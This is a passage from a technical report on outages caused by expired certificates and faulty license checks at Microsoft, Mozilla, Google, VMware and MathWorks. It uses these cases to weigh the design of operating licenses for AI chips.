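| Issue | Someone, or some software, creates a certificate with a later end date | Failed, because the end date did not exist | Done 46 days early |
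| Deliver | The new certificate gets to the machines that need it | Not reached | Failed, because the release was late |
| Install | The machines start using it in place of the old one | Not reached | Not reached in time |
| Verify | Someone checks that the machines are using a valid certificate | First alarms after 75 minutes | The check covered a database, not the servers |

Reminders before expiry would not have prevented either outage. The 2012 leap-day outage did not involve an expiring certificate. In 2013, the team received reminders and acted on them.

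A test with the clock set to February 29 would have found the leap-day bug in advance. Without that test, an alarm that went off whenever a guest agent could not create its certificate would have alerted staff at 4:00 p.m. instead of 5:15 p.m. For Azure Storage, a small program that connected over HTTPS once a day and read the certificate's expiry date would have shown the old certificates still in use on each of the 46 days after January 7. Any customer could have run it, because a server sends its certificate to everyone who connects.

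The storage team renewed its certificate 46 days before the old one expired, but did not install the new one on the servers in time. The real margin was the time left at installation, which was zero, because a new certificate has no effect until the servers use it.

### What Microsoft promised, and the Teams outage of 2020

After the leap-day outage, Microsoft promised better tests for date errors and faster alarms when a guest agent failed. It also said it would change its recovery software to distinguish such failures from broken hardware, and would find ways to disable parts of service management without disabling all of it. It gave every customer of the affected services a 33% credit for the month, whether or not the outage had disrupted their own service.

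Microsoft's 2013 promises dealt with certificates more directly. The company said it would monitor the certificates its live servers were using, as well as those in the Secret Store. It would treat any production certificate with less than three months left as an incident, as urgent as one already affecting customers. It would also automate the tracking of releases that contained certificates, practice emergency replacements, and look for ways to use different certificates, with different expiry dates, in different regions. Microsoft gave affected customers a 25% credit.

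The three-month rule would very probably have prevented the storage outage. It would have raised an incident in late November 2012, and the renewal on January 7 would not have closed it, because the old certificates were still in production.

On February 3, 2020, an authentication certificate expired in Microsoft Teams, a chat and video-meeting service. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft Teams went offline for 3 hours this morning* (2020) quotes Microsoft's announcement of the expiry. People could not sign in, but those already signed in could often keep working. In November 2019, Teams had more than 20 million daily users, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft Teams suffers outage* (2020).

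Petri's *Teams Certificate Outage Causes Office 365 Tenants Concern* gives a timeline based on Microsoft's notices and its report to customers. Users began to have trouble at about 13:00 UTC. Alerts reached engineers at 13:44, and they found the expired certificate 12 minutes later. They deployed a new one at 15:40, but Microsoft did not close the incident until 20:30. Microsoft's traffic limits held back some users because so many were reconnecting at once. At 17:14, engineers began restarting parts of the service, which the article suggests was probably to make them use the new certificate. If so, Microsoft had delivered the certificate by 15:40 but had not yet finished installing it.

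The 2013 rule should have triggered an incident for this certificate in early November 2019. Either the rule did not cover Teams or it did not work. The Azure team had promised the rule, and Teams belonged to Office 365, so the rule may never have covered Teams. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly which step of the renewal failed. Its remedy was to replace certificates automatically where it could and schedule manual renewals where it could not, which would be strange if this certificate had already been on an automatic schedule. Most likely, people forgot to issue a replacement.

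### Later faults at Microsoft

Automatic replacement has also caused outages. In March 2021, customers could not sign in to many Microsoft services for more than 14 hours. PortSwigger's *Teams, Exchange Online, and other services were knocked offline* traces this to the regular replacement of signing keys in Azure Active Directory, the service that handles sign-ins. Staff had marked one old key to be kept because a migration still needed it, but the system deleted it. A renewal can therefore also fail when the old key is removed. Microsoft had been building a backup for sign-ins, but it did not help. It could issue the tokens that show a user has signed in, but applications still could not check them, according to Microsoft's *Notification*.

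In 2025, Azure twice had outages because machines received a bad certificate. On March 18, some routers lost traffic for 79 minutes after an incorrect certificate reached them, according to Azure's preliminary review, which Graphisoft (2025) copied to its status page. On September 26, a software deployment introduced a malformed prefix into a certificate that Azure used to authorize connections in its Switzerland North region, as xorlab (2025) reported from Azure's statement. Engineers corrected the certificate in less than four hours, but full recovery took 22 hours because some machines did not restart by themselves (*Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2025). Neither certificate had expired, so checking expiry dates would not have caught either fault.

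A much longer outage began on August 31, 2026, and may have involved an expired certificate. It disrupted Microsoft's email service and then Teams, file storage and other products. Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026) puts full recovery at 10:00 UTC on September 3, about 67 hours after the start. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces an administrator's error message, which described an internal certificate as expired. Microsoft blamed a "core authentication configuration" and added, in an update quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down?*, that a misconfiguration might be keeping authentication components from reaching some of its servers. These explanations could both be true. If one of those components was a renewed certificate, the outage repeated the 2013 storage failure. But that is a guess from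 one error message, and Suped notes that Microsoft's public summary does not mention an expired certificate.

A later outage also tested Microsoft's promise about recovery software. On September 29, 2026, an overload in Azure's Sweden Central region kept copies of an internal service from connecting to their database. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, an automatic health check treated each copy that could not connect as unhealthy and restarted it, which put more load on the rest. No certificate was involved, but as in 2012, the automatic recovery made the outage worse. Azure's AI services in the region had errors and delays for almost six hours, and began to recover only when engineers removed the health check's dependence on the database.

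## Firefox add-ons, 2019, and Chromecast, 2025: expiry on devices already in users' hands

Microsoft owned every server on which its storage certificates expired, and its engineers still needed about ten hours to replace them for most customers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Google, which makes the Chromecast, had to repair certificates on devices their users owned. A vendor can't log in to those devices, so it has to publish a repair and wait for each device to download it. A device may be switched off, behind a company's web filter, or running software too old to use the repair. The vendor also has more difficulty checking that a new certificate is in use, because it can't monitor many of the devices that need it.

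### How Firefox checks an add-on

Add-ons are small programs, mostly by outside developers, that give Firefox extra features such as ad blocking. Mozilla began requiring a digital signature on every add-on in 2015, after serious trouble with malicious ones. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes a chain of three certificates behind each signature:

1. Mozilla builds a root certificate into every copy of Firefox. It keeps the matching private key offline, in a hardened device made for storing keys.
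2. Every few years, Mozilla uses the root key to sign an intermediate certificate. The intermediate's key stays online for everyday work.
3. For each add-on, Mozilla creates a separate certificate, signs it with the intermediate key, and uses it to sign the add-on.

Firefox accepts an add-on if it can follow a chain of valid certificates from the add-on up to the root. This arrangement protects the root key because staff rarely have to use it. But nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons shared one intermediate certificate, so those add-ons all became invalid when it expired on May 4, 2019. The technical account puts the expiry just after 1 a.m. UTC, Friday evening in California, while Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* puts it at midnight UTC.

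Firefox still opened web pages, but Mooney estimates that 40 to 50% of users had add-ons, and for many of those users the web was barely usable without them.

### Mozilla knew the date

Unlike O2 and SoftBank, Mozilla had known the expiry date since it issued the certificate two years earlier. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) states that staff had generated a replacement and planned to deploy it. But the team that ran the signing service saw no urgency because it believed that Firefox ignored the expiry dates of signing certificates.

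That belief was half right. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) explains that, after an earlier incident, Mozilla had turned off the date check for each add-on's own certificate. But Firefox still checked the date of the intermediate certificate, through a general security library that its add-on code called. Saint-Andre and Miller found that the programmers who worked on the add-on code might not have realized this. The library's maintainers were not responsible for how other teams used it, and the testers did not know they needed to test for an expiring intermediate. As at SoftBank, nobody had tried the software with the clock set forward.

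Saint-Andre and Miller also ask whether Firefox needed to reject the old add-ons at all. It could have accepted any signature that Mozilla made while the certificate was valid, and required a current certificate only for new add-ons. A safe add-on does not become dangerous when its signer's certificate expires. But the browser would need trustworthy evidence of when Mozilla made the signature, because otherwise a thief with an old signing key could backdate a malicious add-on.

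### Why the failures took a day to spread

Firefox users lost their add-ons gradually, whereas SoftBank's 4G network failed all at once. Each browser checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times for different users, so the wait until the next check acted as an accidental grace period of up to a day.

Mozilla learned of the problem at about 6 p.m. Pacific time from users' complaints on Twitter, Reddit and elsewhere. It used the grace period to send out a change that postponed browsers' next check. This could not restore add-ons that Firefox had already disabled, but it protected users whose browsers had not yet run the check.

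Mooney puts this change about six hours after the start. If the daily checks were spread evenly, a quarter of the browsers in continuous use would have disabled their add-ons by then. Browsers looked for such changes every six hours, so they would have waited another three hours on average, and a further eighth would have disabled their add-ons in that time. On these assumptions, the change could have spared somewhat more than half of the browsers able to receive it. This estimate is rough because many people switch their computers off at night.

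### A repair through a system meant for experiments

Mozilla rejected the obvious repair, signing every add-on again under a new certificate, because its signing service was not built to handle so many at once. Users would also have had to manually update any add-on they had installed from somewhere other than Mozilla's servers. Engineers therefore worked on two other repairs in parallel: a new version of Firefox that would check certificates against a different date, and a replacement intermediate certificate, which was ready first.

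The replacement had the same name and public key as the expired intermediate certificate, but later dates. A signature depends on the key, so everything Mozilla had signed with the old intermediate was also valid under the new one. Firefox could use the replacement for old add-ons because it looks for a valid chain among all the certificates it has, including ones that did not come with the add-on. Adding one small file to each browser would therefore make thousands of add-ons work again without changing them.

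To deliver that file, Mozilla used Studies, a feature it had built to run experiments on users' browsers. Studies could send a system add-on, which has access to Firefox's internal functions. This one would install the new certificate and make Firefox recheck all its add-ons. Firefox would have rejected an add-on signed under the expired certificate, so the engineers signed this one under the new certificate. Firefox could verify it before installing the new certificate because add-ons carry their certificate chain with them.

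Mozilla released the fix at 2:44 a.m. Pacific time, 8 hours and 44 minutes after the team first heard of the problem. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key. The first few certificates were not quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. The system add-on also needed a signature, but Mozilla had switched off its signing service at the start of the outage, so the engineers had to work around that. Most users received the fix 6 to 12 hours after its release.

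It isn't clear why the engineers could not use the replacement certificate that Mozilla had generated before the outage. It may have had a new name or key, in which case it would have worked only for new add-ons.

### Whom the fix missed, and what it cost

Studies could not reach everyone. Mozilla listed five groups:

| Users | Why Studies did not reach them |
|---|---|
| People who had turned off Studies or Telemetry, the usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla | Studies worked only with both turned on |
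| People with Firefox on Android phones | That version had no Studies |
| People with certain repackaged copies of the Extended Support Release (ESR), a slower-changing edition of Firefox | These copies did not send Telemetry unless someone chose to |
| People behind filters that decrypt web traffic, as some workplaces use | Firefox's security checks on add-on downloads clash with such filters |
| People with very old versions | The versions were too old for Studies |

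For the first four groups, Mozilla released an updated version of Firefox with the new certificate within 48 hours. People with repackaged copies had to wait for the maintainers of those copies. Mozilla at first told the last group to upgrade, but later offered extensions that users of versions 47 to 60 could install by hand, according to its running notice about the outage.

Because the first fix was linked to Telemetry, anyone who had refused to send usage data had to start sending it to get the fix. Mozilla did not want this data and deleted everything it had collected since May 4. According to Mooney, this meant losing a week of Telemetry from all desktop users, including data that people had been happy to share. The outage also disrupted other experiments that Mozilla was running through Studies. Eric Rescorla, Firefox's chief technology officer, who wrote Mozilla's technical account,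 admitted that he had Studies turned off in his own browser.

Mozilla could have sent the fix through Balrog, its ordinary update system, which did not require Telemetry. But browsers contacted Balrog every 12 hours and Studies every six, so a browser left running would wait an average of six hours for a fix through Balrog and three through Studies. Studies therefore reached these users about three hours sooner on average, but missed everyone who had opted out. During the outage, some staff thought the Balrog interval was 24 hours, which would have made the difference seem like about nine hours.

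Some users also lost data their add-ons had stored, including settings in Multi-Account Containers, which keeps a person's online accounts separate. Mozilla could not find a fix that avoided this.

The last fix came out on May 24, 20 days after the expiry. By then Mozilla had released eight versions of the system add-on and six updated versions of Firefox. Some of these releases were for older versions of Firefox that needed their own fix, but others corrected defects in earlier fixes. Mozilla partly blamed hurried testing. The outage had begun on a Friday night, and Mozilla could not reach its outside testers through the normal channels.

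### Chromecast: the phone rejects a working device

A Chromecast plugs into a television and plays video chosen on a phone. On March 9, 2025, the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio, a version for loudspeakers, stopped working with Google's apps, and owners saw an "untrusted device" error. Google had discontinued the product line the year before, and some people suspected it had disabled the devices deliberately, according to Engadget's *Google apologizes for Chromecast outage and promises a fix*.

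Google told owners that it had identified the cause but did not say what it was. The public explanation came mainly from Tom Hebb, a former Meta software engineer who studies Chromecasts as a hobby. Before a phone sends anything to a Chromecast, Google's app checks that the device is genuine by verifying the device's own certificate against an intermediate certificate. Android Authority, reporting Hebb's analysis, wrote that Google had made the intermediate certificate for second-generation Chromecasts valid for only ten years. When it expired, the app could no longer confirm that any of them was genuine.

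Two observations support this explanation. Owners on Google's support forum found that they could set up a Chromecast again by changing the date on their phone, which strongly suggests that the fault depended on a date. Thomson, who covered the outage for The Register, wrote that some apps from other companies, such as the video player VLC, should still have worked. The failed check was almost certainly in Google's app rather than on its servers, where CyberInsider places it, because changing a phone's date would not affect a server.

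The Chromecasts could therefore still play video, but they had become unusable because other software would not connect to them. Google could fix this either by giving the devices a new certificate or by changing the app to accept the old one, and it eventually did both.

Google (2025) acknowledged the fault on its forum on March 10 and began sending out new firmware on March 13. The firmware's build date suggested that Google had produced it in just over two days, which impressed Hebb because the hardware was ten years old. According to CyberInsider, the update mainly replaced the old certificate with a new one that used the same key, much as Mozilla had done. The new certificate lasts until 2045. On March 17, eight days after the problem began, Google declared it fixed for everyone who had not reset their device.

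### Why a factory reset made the repair harder

Many owners had factory-reset their Chromecast before Google warned them not to. This is a normal first step when a gadget stops working, and Thomson reports that it was the first advice owners received. Several complained on the forum that Google's troubleshooting guide still recommended it.

The reset erased the Wi-Fi password, which took the device offline. Its owner would normally reconnect it with the Google Home app, but the app rejected the device because its certificate had expired. The device therefore could not get online to download the firmware with the new certificate.

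Google got around this by updating the app, which phones download from app stores that don't depend on a Chromecast's certificate. It began releasing the new version on March 17 and expected it to reach every user on March 20, so owners who had reset their devices waited up to 11 days. Those who had left their devices plugged in and online needed at most to restart them.

### A root certificate that expired on schedule

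On March 14, 2025, while Google was still repairing Chromecasts, the root certificate for Firefox add-ons expired. This could have been worse than the 2019 outage, which Mozilla fixed by issuing a new intermediate certificate. That fix worked because every browser already contained a valid root certificate. Once the root has expired, the browser needs a new one.

Mozilla had years to prepare for the 2025 expiry. After the 2019 outage, Mooney listed planning for it as a follow-up task, and Saint-Andre and Miller treated 2025 as the deadline for better certificate management because the replacement intermediate would expire that year. Mozilla added a new root certificate to Firefox 128, released in July 2024, eight months before the old one expired. It also added one to ESR 115.13, which ran on computers too old for Firefox 128, such as those with Windows 7. Before the expiry, it publicly warned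 people with older versions to update.

Anyone who had updated Firefox in those eight months already had the new root. Mozilla warned that browsers without the update could lose their add-ons and stop playing copy-protected video. Users could fix this by installing a newer version, which had been available all along. No failures like those of 2019 are known to have followed, though there is no known public count of the browsers that missed the deadline.

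Firefox's two expiries were technically similar, but in 2025 Mozilla delivered the new certificate before the old one expired. It used ordinary updates, which most users installed without noticing, so it did not need Studies or an overnight drive to fetch a key. Google could have done the same for the Chromecast, since it had set the expiry date itself ten years earlier.

### Which devices wait longest

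In an emergency repair, a device stays out of service until the vendor makes a fix and the device receives it. More engineers can shorten only the time needed to make the fix. Mozilla took almost nine hours, and most users then waited another 6 to 12 hours to receive the fix. A few had still not received any fix by Monday. A Chromecast left in a drawer for a year would not receive a fix until it was next used, and an AI data center kept off the internet for security would have to wait for someone to bring the fix in by hand.

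A device that comes online can receive a fix only over a connection that works without the expired certificate. Chromecasts still on Wi-Fi could download new firmware even while Google's apps were rejecting them, but those that had been reset could not until Google changed the app. Mozilla could send a fix to Firefox only because it happened to have a system for experiments that could deliver one. Rescorla concluded that Mozilla needed a way to update browsers "even when — especially when — everything else is down," and that users should be able to receive such updates without joining experiments.

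A vendor also has to be willing to keep making fixes. Hebb expected certificates in other Google products, including the Chromecast Ultra, Google Home and Google Home Mini, to expire soon, and Thomson gave the years as 2026 and 2027. According to Android Authority's *Your Chromecast may have just reached the end of the road*, Google's support page in May 2026 listed nearly every Chromecast model, including the Ultra and the two that failed in 2025, as no longer receiving security updates. The replacement certificates, which last until 2045, will therefore outlast Google's support by almost 20 years. Google does not appear to have said whether it has replaced the certificates in the other products.

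Later in 2026, an update to the Google Home app left some owners unable to set up older Chromecast and Google Home devices for weeks. *Google finally brings some relief to older Chromecast owners* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on September 2 that Google had fixed the fault in version 4.26 of the app. Nobody is known to have linked the fault to a certificate, and Keverenge considers it a software glitch. Google fixed it even though it had stopped supporting most of the older Chromecasts, but until then their owners could not tell whether a fix was coming or Google had abandoned their devices.

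## VMware, 2008, and Windows activation, 2007 and 2018: license checks that refused paying customers

The certificates in Firefox and the Chromecast showed that an add-on or a device was genuine, and neither Mozilla nor Google wanted their expiry to stop customers from using what they already had. A license check is meant to block or restrict a product when it finds no valid license, so it is the closest existing match to an operating license for a chip. Such checks have also refused paying customers, as happened to users of VMware's server software in August 2008 and to Windows users in August 2007 and November 2018.

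### A time limit left in finished software

VMware sells hypervisors, programs that run several virtual machines on one physical server, called the host. On July 27, 2008, it released Update 2 for ESX 3.5, its main hypervisor. It released a free edition, ESXi, a day later.

Software companies often put an expiry date in test versions so that people stop using them once the finished version comes out. VMware did this while developing ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2, and its *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes the problem to "a build timeout that was mistakenly left enabled." Paul Maritz, VMware's new chief executive, told customers that the product license expired when a host's clock reached 12:00 a.m. on August 12, according to Campus Technology's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008). The update was then 16 days old.

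From that moment, a host would not start a virtual machine. It wrote "This product has expired" in a log file, but the administrator's screen showed only a general system error, so people had to search the logs to learn that licensing was involved. This happened regardless of whether the customer had paid or how much time was left on the license. The fault was in code on the host, so a working license server would not have prevented it.

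Some customers argued on VMware's forum that this was forgotten test code, not a licensing problem, but Martin Niemar, a VMware marketing manager, called it a licensing problem in ZDNet UK's *VMware bug causes worldwide disruption* (2008). Either way, a check that VMware had written to keep people from running unsupported software stopped people who were entitled to run it. AusCERT's *VMware ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 patch causing error* (2008), a security alert that passed on a Canadian government bulletin, listed the impact as "Denial of Service."

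### Why running machines kept running

The host checked the license only when someone started a virtual machine, woke a suspended one, or used VMotion to move a running one to another host. Machines already running kept running. Ferguson (2008), in *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update*, wrote that virtual machines shut down at midnight. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Niemar advised keeping machines running until a patch was ready, and Kilham (2008), in *BIG bug in ESX 3.5 Update 2*, the forum post that first drew wide attention to the fault, reported that running machines were fine.

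If a license check runs only at start-up, a fault in it causes a gradual outage instead of a sudden one. If a company restarts each virtual machine once a month on average, at evenly spread times, about 3% of its machines would fail the faulty check on the first day. If the host had checked continuously, all of them would have stopped at midnight. The delay works like Firefox's accidental grace period, but it can last for months because servers can run that long without a restart.

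The protection lasts only while nothing else goes wrong. Many companies relied on a VMware feature that restarts virtual machines on another host when their own host fails. In *How a PR Miracle can save VMware from itself*, an angry but technically informed essay, the VMware user martums (2008) points out that this feature failed too. A broken power supply that would normally have interrupted service for a few minutes could have interrupted it for a day on August 12. One customer, writing in the same forum thread as a user named Tony, described "walking on eggshells" in case something happened that required restarting or moving a machine.

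A power cut would have been worse, because every machine in the building would have needed to start at once. Something similar happened on a small scale at *InformationWeek*'s own test lab, where staff had installed Update 2 promptly, as good security practice requires, and had switched the lab off on the Friday before. The magazine's *Patch Discipline, VMware, August 12th* reports that the lab's machines would not start again on the Tuesday, while a sister lab that had neglected the update had no trouble.

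A start-up check is also weak enforcement, because someone with an unlicensed copy can avoid it by never restarting. The user of an AI chip that checked its license only at start-up could do the same.

### Midnight, one time zone at a time

VMware's time limit depended on the date on each host's own clock, so the fault appeared as each region reached midnight, first in Australia and Asia, then in Europe and then in the Americas. Ericsson's certificate, by contrast, expired everywhere at the same moment.

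Kilham worked for a car-finance company in Australia. The expiry message appears in his logs at 10:40 a.m. on August 12, more than ten hours after the license expired, presumably because nobody there had started or moved a machine before then. VMware's support staff already knew of the problem. According to martums, Kilham posted his warning at 12:38 p.m. in Melbourne, still the evening of August 11 in America. VMware removed Update 2 from its website that evening, Pacific time.

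VMware released a patch at about 9 p.m. on August 12, according to Babcock (2008), in *VMware Issues Patch For Hypervisor Bug*. If that is Pacific time, as in VMware's own notices, customers in different places had very different amounts of warning and waited for different lengths of time:

| City | Kilham's post, relative to local expiry | Patch, relative to local expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 12.6 hours after | 38 hours after |
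| Tokyo | 11.6 hours after | 37 hours after |
| London | 3.6 hours after | 29 hours after |
| New York | 1.4 hours before | 24 hours after |
| San Francisco | 4.4 hours before | 21 hours after |

Americans could in principle have acted before their own licenses expired, for instance by starting every machine they would need the next day, but few seem to have had the chance. One customer replying to Kilham had learned of the fault from Slashdot, a technology news site, two hours before VMware's email arrived.

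Nobody knows how many customers the fault affected. InternetNews' *VMware May Be Hit Hard by Hypervisor Error* reports that VMware claimed more than 120,000 customers but had no estimate of how many had installed the update. Campus Technology cites a report that VMware's Australian office knew of few incidents. Most companies test an update for longer than two weeks before installing it on their main servers, so the short delay before the fault took effect probably kept the number down. martums argued that a 90- or 180-day limit could have been catastrophic. SoftBank's experience supports this, since its certificate expired only after every switch was running the new software.

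### Turning the clock back

Within hours, customers found that they could start machines again immediately by turning off the service that keeps the host's clock correct and setting the date to August 10. Chromecast owners later used the same trick on their phones.

Virtual machines often copy the time from their host, so setting the host's clock back might make a database record Tuesday's orders as Sunday's. VMware warned that the change could break database servers, mail servers and the systems that manage users' accounts. Administrators could avoid this by first setting each virtual machine to ignore the host's clock, but in a large company those machines belong to many people. One customer had to ask every administrator in his department to change the setting.

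ZDNet UK reported that some organizations could not use the remedy of changing their clocks, for legal or technical reasons. A customer on the forum gave banks and lotteries as examples. Niemar conceded that a customer who had to turn machines off and couldn't change the date had no fix available.

The remedy worked because any administrator could get past the check by setting back the date. A customer whose license had really expired could have done the same. A scheme that has to hold against determined cheats needs a clock that the owner can't change, or a meter like the one in Petrie's design, which has no date to set back. With either, VMware's customers could only have waited for the patch, unless the vendor had built in an emergency override. VMware said in its notice that it had not: "There is no licensing backdoor in our code." A vendor that did build one would have to keep it from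 people without a license, who would want it at least as much as paying customers would.

### A patch that needed the blocked function

VMware's patch corrected the check, but installing it was awkward. Before patching a host, an administrator normally moves its running virtual machines to another host. The fault prevented this, because an unpatched host would not accept them. The administrator therefore had to switch off the virtual machines on the first host to patch it, unless the company had a host with an older version of the software or was willing to set a host's clock back.

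Tony chose a host whose virtual machines could tolerate a short interruption, shut them down, installed the patch and started them again, all in under ten minutes. He could then move machines from his other hosts to the patched one, so he patched the rest without stopping anything. Another customer in the same thread tried to have VMware's update tool move the machines off the second host before patching it. Every move failed at 10%, and he had to power the machines off.

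VMware looked for a way to apply the patch without moving or restarting machines, but its tests had not found one that worked consistently, according to an email reproduced by ntpro.nl (2008). It later offered help with another method, its *alternative installation process for ESX 3.5U2 patches*, for customers who had no spare host, could not schedule any downtime, or had internal rules that kept them from changing a server quickly. The patch's release on Tuesday evening did not immediately solve the problem for these customers.

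The complete replacement for Update 2 took longer. VMware first promised it for noon on August 13, then for 6 p.m., and released it early on August 14 because testing took more time than planned. It was sensible to release the small patch first, since customers who already had the faulty version needed it sooner.

VMware admitted to a gap in its testing. Running the finished software with the clock set three weeks ahead would have exposed the fault, and a similar test would have exposed SoftBank's. In September, Maritz wrote that VMware had removed time limits from all maintenance releases of its business products and would stop using them in other products (Ferguson, *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems*, 2008). The company was also redesigning its licensing. One customer on the forum had wanted it to go further, so that a failed license check would slow a machine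 down or restrict some features instead of preventing it from starting. Some proposals for chip licenses include the same idea.

### Windows, 2007: the servers answer wrongly

That week, *vmware fail closed goat award*, a post on Microsoft's website, made fun of VMware and remarked that it is sometimes better to fail open. Microsoft already had a license check that failed open when its servers were down, but that check had refused thousands of paying customers a year earlier.

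Windows Genuine Advantage was Microsoft's program for detecting counterfeit copies of Windows. Microsoft's servers handled activation, which registered a copy's product key, and validation, which later checked that the copy was genuine. On Friday, August 24, 2007, staff accidentally sent unfinished code to these servers. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that the servers had not yet received a change that strengthened the encryption of product keys, so they declined requests they should have accepted.

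Staff undid the change, which fixed activation in less than 30 minutes. They expected this to fix validation too, but the validation servers kept rejecting genuine copies. Nobody noticed at first because, as with Azure Storage's certificates in 2013, staff had completed a task and had no check on what customers were getting. Microsoft learned of the fault that evening from its support lines and forum.

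The wrong results lasted from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday to about 11:15 a.m. on Saturday, nearly 20 hours. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reports that fewer than 12,000 computers were affected worldwide. That is a tiny share of Windows computers, presumably because only those that checked in during those hours could get a wrong result. If every computer had been required to check in once a week, at evenly spread times, a fault of that length would have affected about 12% of them.

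A computer that failed validation displayed a message that its copy of Windows was not genuine. On Windows Vista, it also lost several features:

- Aero, the decorative version of the desktop.
- ReadyBoost, which uses a memory stick to speed up the computer.
- Part of Windows Defender, which still looked for every threat but removed only severe ones.
- Optional updates, though security updates remained available.

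The computer otherwise worked, and the failure did not start the 30-day countdown that Microsoft used for copies nobody had activated.

Even after Microsoft repaired the servers, the owner of each affected computer had to visit its website, validate Windows again and restart, according to Microsoft's *Validation Issue Fix* (2007). Some had already wasted a day. One customer spent about two hours trying changes that Microsoft's support staff suggested and two more reinstalling Windows, without success. The next day he erased everything and installed Windows again. He later realized that this had worked only because Microsoft had fixed the servers in the meantime. After the fault was over, support staff also told at least one person that it would last until Tuesday.

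A false refusal can also look like evidence against the customer. A software developer in Germany wrote in a comment on Microsoft's explanation that he had been sure someone had stolen his license key, and had accused his son and a friend of his daughter. The people he reached by phone didn't know about the fault and also questioned the key. If an issuer wrongly declined to renew a license for AI chips, their owner might face similar suspicion, with more at stake.

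### Silent and wrong issuers

Microsoft insisted that the event was not an outage. Its system would "default to genuine" if the servers were unavailable, so an outage would have let every customer pass. This time, the servers were up and gave the wrong answer. Michael Cherry, an analyst who followed Microsoft, criticized the company for refusing to use the word, in Cherry (2007), in *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage*. Customers had lost features they had paid for, so for them the word was fair. But Microsoft's distinction is a real one, and it shows where failing open stops helping:

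| What the computer receives | If it fails open on silence | If it fails closed on silence |
|---|---|---|
| An approval | Works normally | Works normally |
| No answer | Works normally | Stops, at once or after a grace period |
| A correct refusal | Loses features or stops | Loses features or stops |
| A mistaken refusal | Loses features or stops | Loses features or stops |

Failing open would protect customers only when the computer gets no answer, such as when an issuer's servers crash or an attacker takes them offline, as a ransomware attack did to the software company MathWorks in 2025. It does nothing about a mistaken refusal, because the computer has received an answer and cannot detect that it is wrong. Programmers could make the computer ignore refusals as well, but then the check would no longer stop anyone.

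A reader of Microsoft's explanation suggested disconnecting the validation servers until they were fixed. This would probably have worked, because the check failed open, meaning that a computer passed if it got no response. It would also have let counterfeit copies through for only a few hours. But under a license that fails closed, disconnecting a faulty issuer would also cut off the customers whose requests it was still handling correctly, and they would have only the time left on their current licenses.

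Another reader proposed that a computer check with a second server before treating a copy as counterfeit. This helps if only one server is wrong. In August 2007 Microsoft had sent the same bad code to its production servers, so a second server might well have returned the same wrong result. The second server would need to run different software, or at least receive changes on a different day.

A chip in Petrie's design could not distinguish an issuer that failed to respond from one that responded wrongly, because in both cases it would have no valid license. Stored licenses would keep the chip running for a while after either failure. They would not help with a fault like VMware's, because a check that wrongly rejects one valid license would probably reject the stored ones too.

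### Windows 10 Pro, 2018: a milder refusal and an automatic repair

On November 8, 2018, people with Windows 10 Pro, the edition for businesses and professionals, began to see messages that their copy was not activated. Some messages told them to install the cheaper Home edition. A customer posted a Microsoft support agent's reply on the company's forum (Microsoft, 2018). The agent blamed "a temporary issue with Microsoft's activation server" and listed Japan, Korea and America among the places affected.

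According to The Register (2018), most reports came from people who had upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, though some had installed Windows 10 from scratch. One owner's laptop had come with a Windows 8 Pro sticker, but a diagnostic tool showed a Home license. The server had evidently misidentified the edition some customers owned. Microsoft does not appear to have explained how this happened, and it published no count of the computers affected.

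Accounts of the damage differ. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft fixes activation issue that invalidated Windows 10 Pro licenses* (2018) relays reports that some computers had switched to the Home edition by themselves, which would have removed features people had paid for. Microsoft said that customers could keep using Pro as usual and would only see a message on the screen, according to a statement quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces Fix for Windows 10 Pro Activation Problems* (2018). Perhaps both are true, and only a small minority of computers switched. Customers might also have believed the message and paid for a second license, a possibility HotHardware raised in *Microsoft Identifies Windows 10 Pro Activation Rollback Issue, Promises Quick Fix*, though it knew of no case.

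The support agent had predicted a repair within one to two business days. On November 9, Microsoft said that it was restoring activation automatically and that the message would disappear within 24 hours. Customers who didn't want to wait could run a troubleshooting tool in the settings menu. In 2007, by contrast, each customer had to find out about the fault, visit a website and restart.

Microsoft could repair these computers remotely because the failed license check had left them running and online. It could be that lenient because a counterfeit copy that works for a few extra days costs it very little money. VMware's customers had to install their patch themselves, often while their machines were switched off.

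## MathWorks, 2025: a ransomware attack on a license issuer

In May 2025, a ransomware attack left MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, unable to activate licenses for ten days. In a ransomware attack, intruders typically encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Some MathWorks customers could not start their software, while others kept working because everything they needed was on their own computers or networks. During both Windows faults, by contrast, Microsoft's activation servers kept responding, and Microsoft repaired each fault within about two days.

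MATLAB is a program for mathematical computing, popular with engineers and scientists. Greig reports in *MATLAB developer bringing systems back online following ransomware attack* that MATLAB has millions of users and that about 6,500 colleges and universities use MathWorks products. There is no known public count of the people who lost access.

### Ten days without activation, 18 to full recovery

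MathWorks posted its first notice at 7:54 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, May 18, and it mentioned only "an issue with multiple applications." Customers did not learn the cause from the company until May 26, when it announced the attack and said that it had notified federal law enforcement. Its status page, MathWorks' *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025), gives this sequence:

| Posted (Eastern time) | What had returned | Days since first notice |
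|---|---|---|
| May 21, 3:45 p.m. | Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication for MathWorks accounts | 2.8 |
| May 23, 9:41 a.m. | MATLAB Online and MATLAB Mobile | 4.6 |
| May 26, 3:06 p.m. | MATLAB Grader, which marks students' work, for existing users | 7.8 |
| May 28, 9:31 p.m. | Downloads, and the License Center in degraded form | 10.1 |
| May 29, 5:11 p.m. | Full account service | 10.9 |
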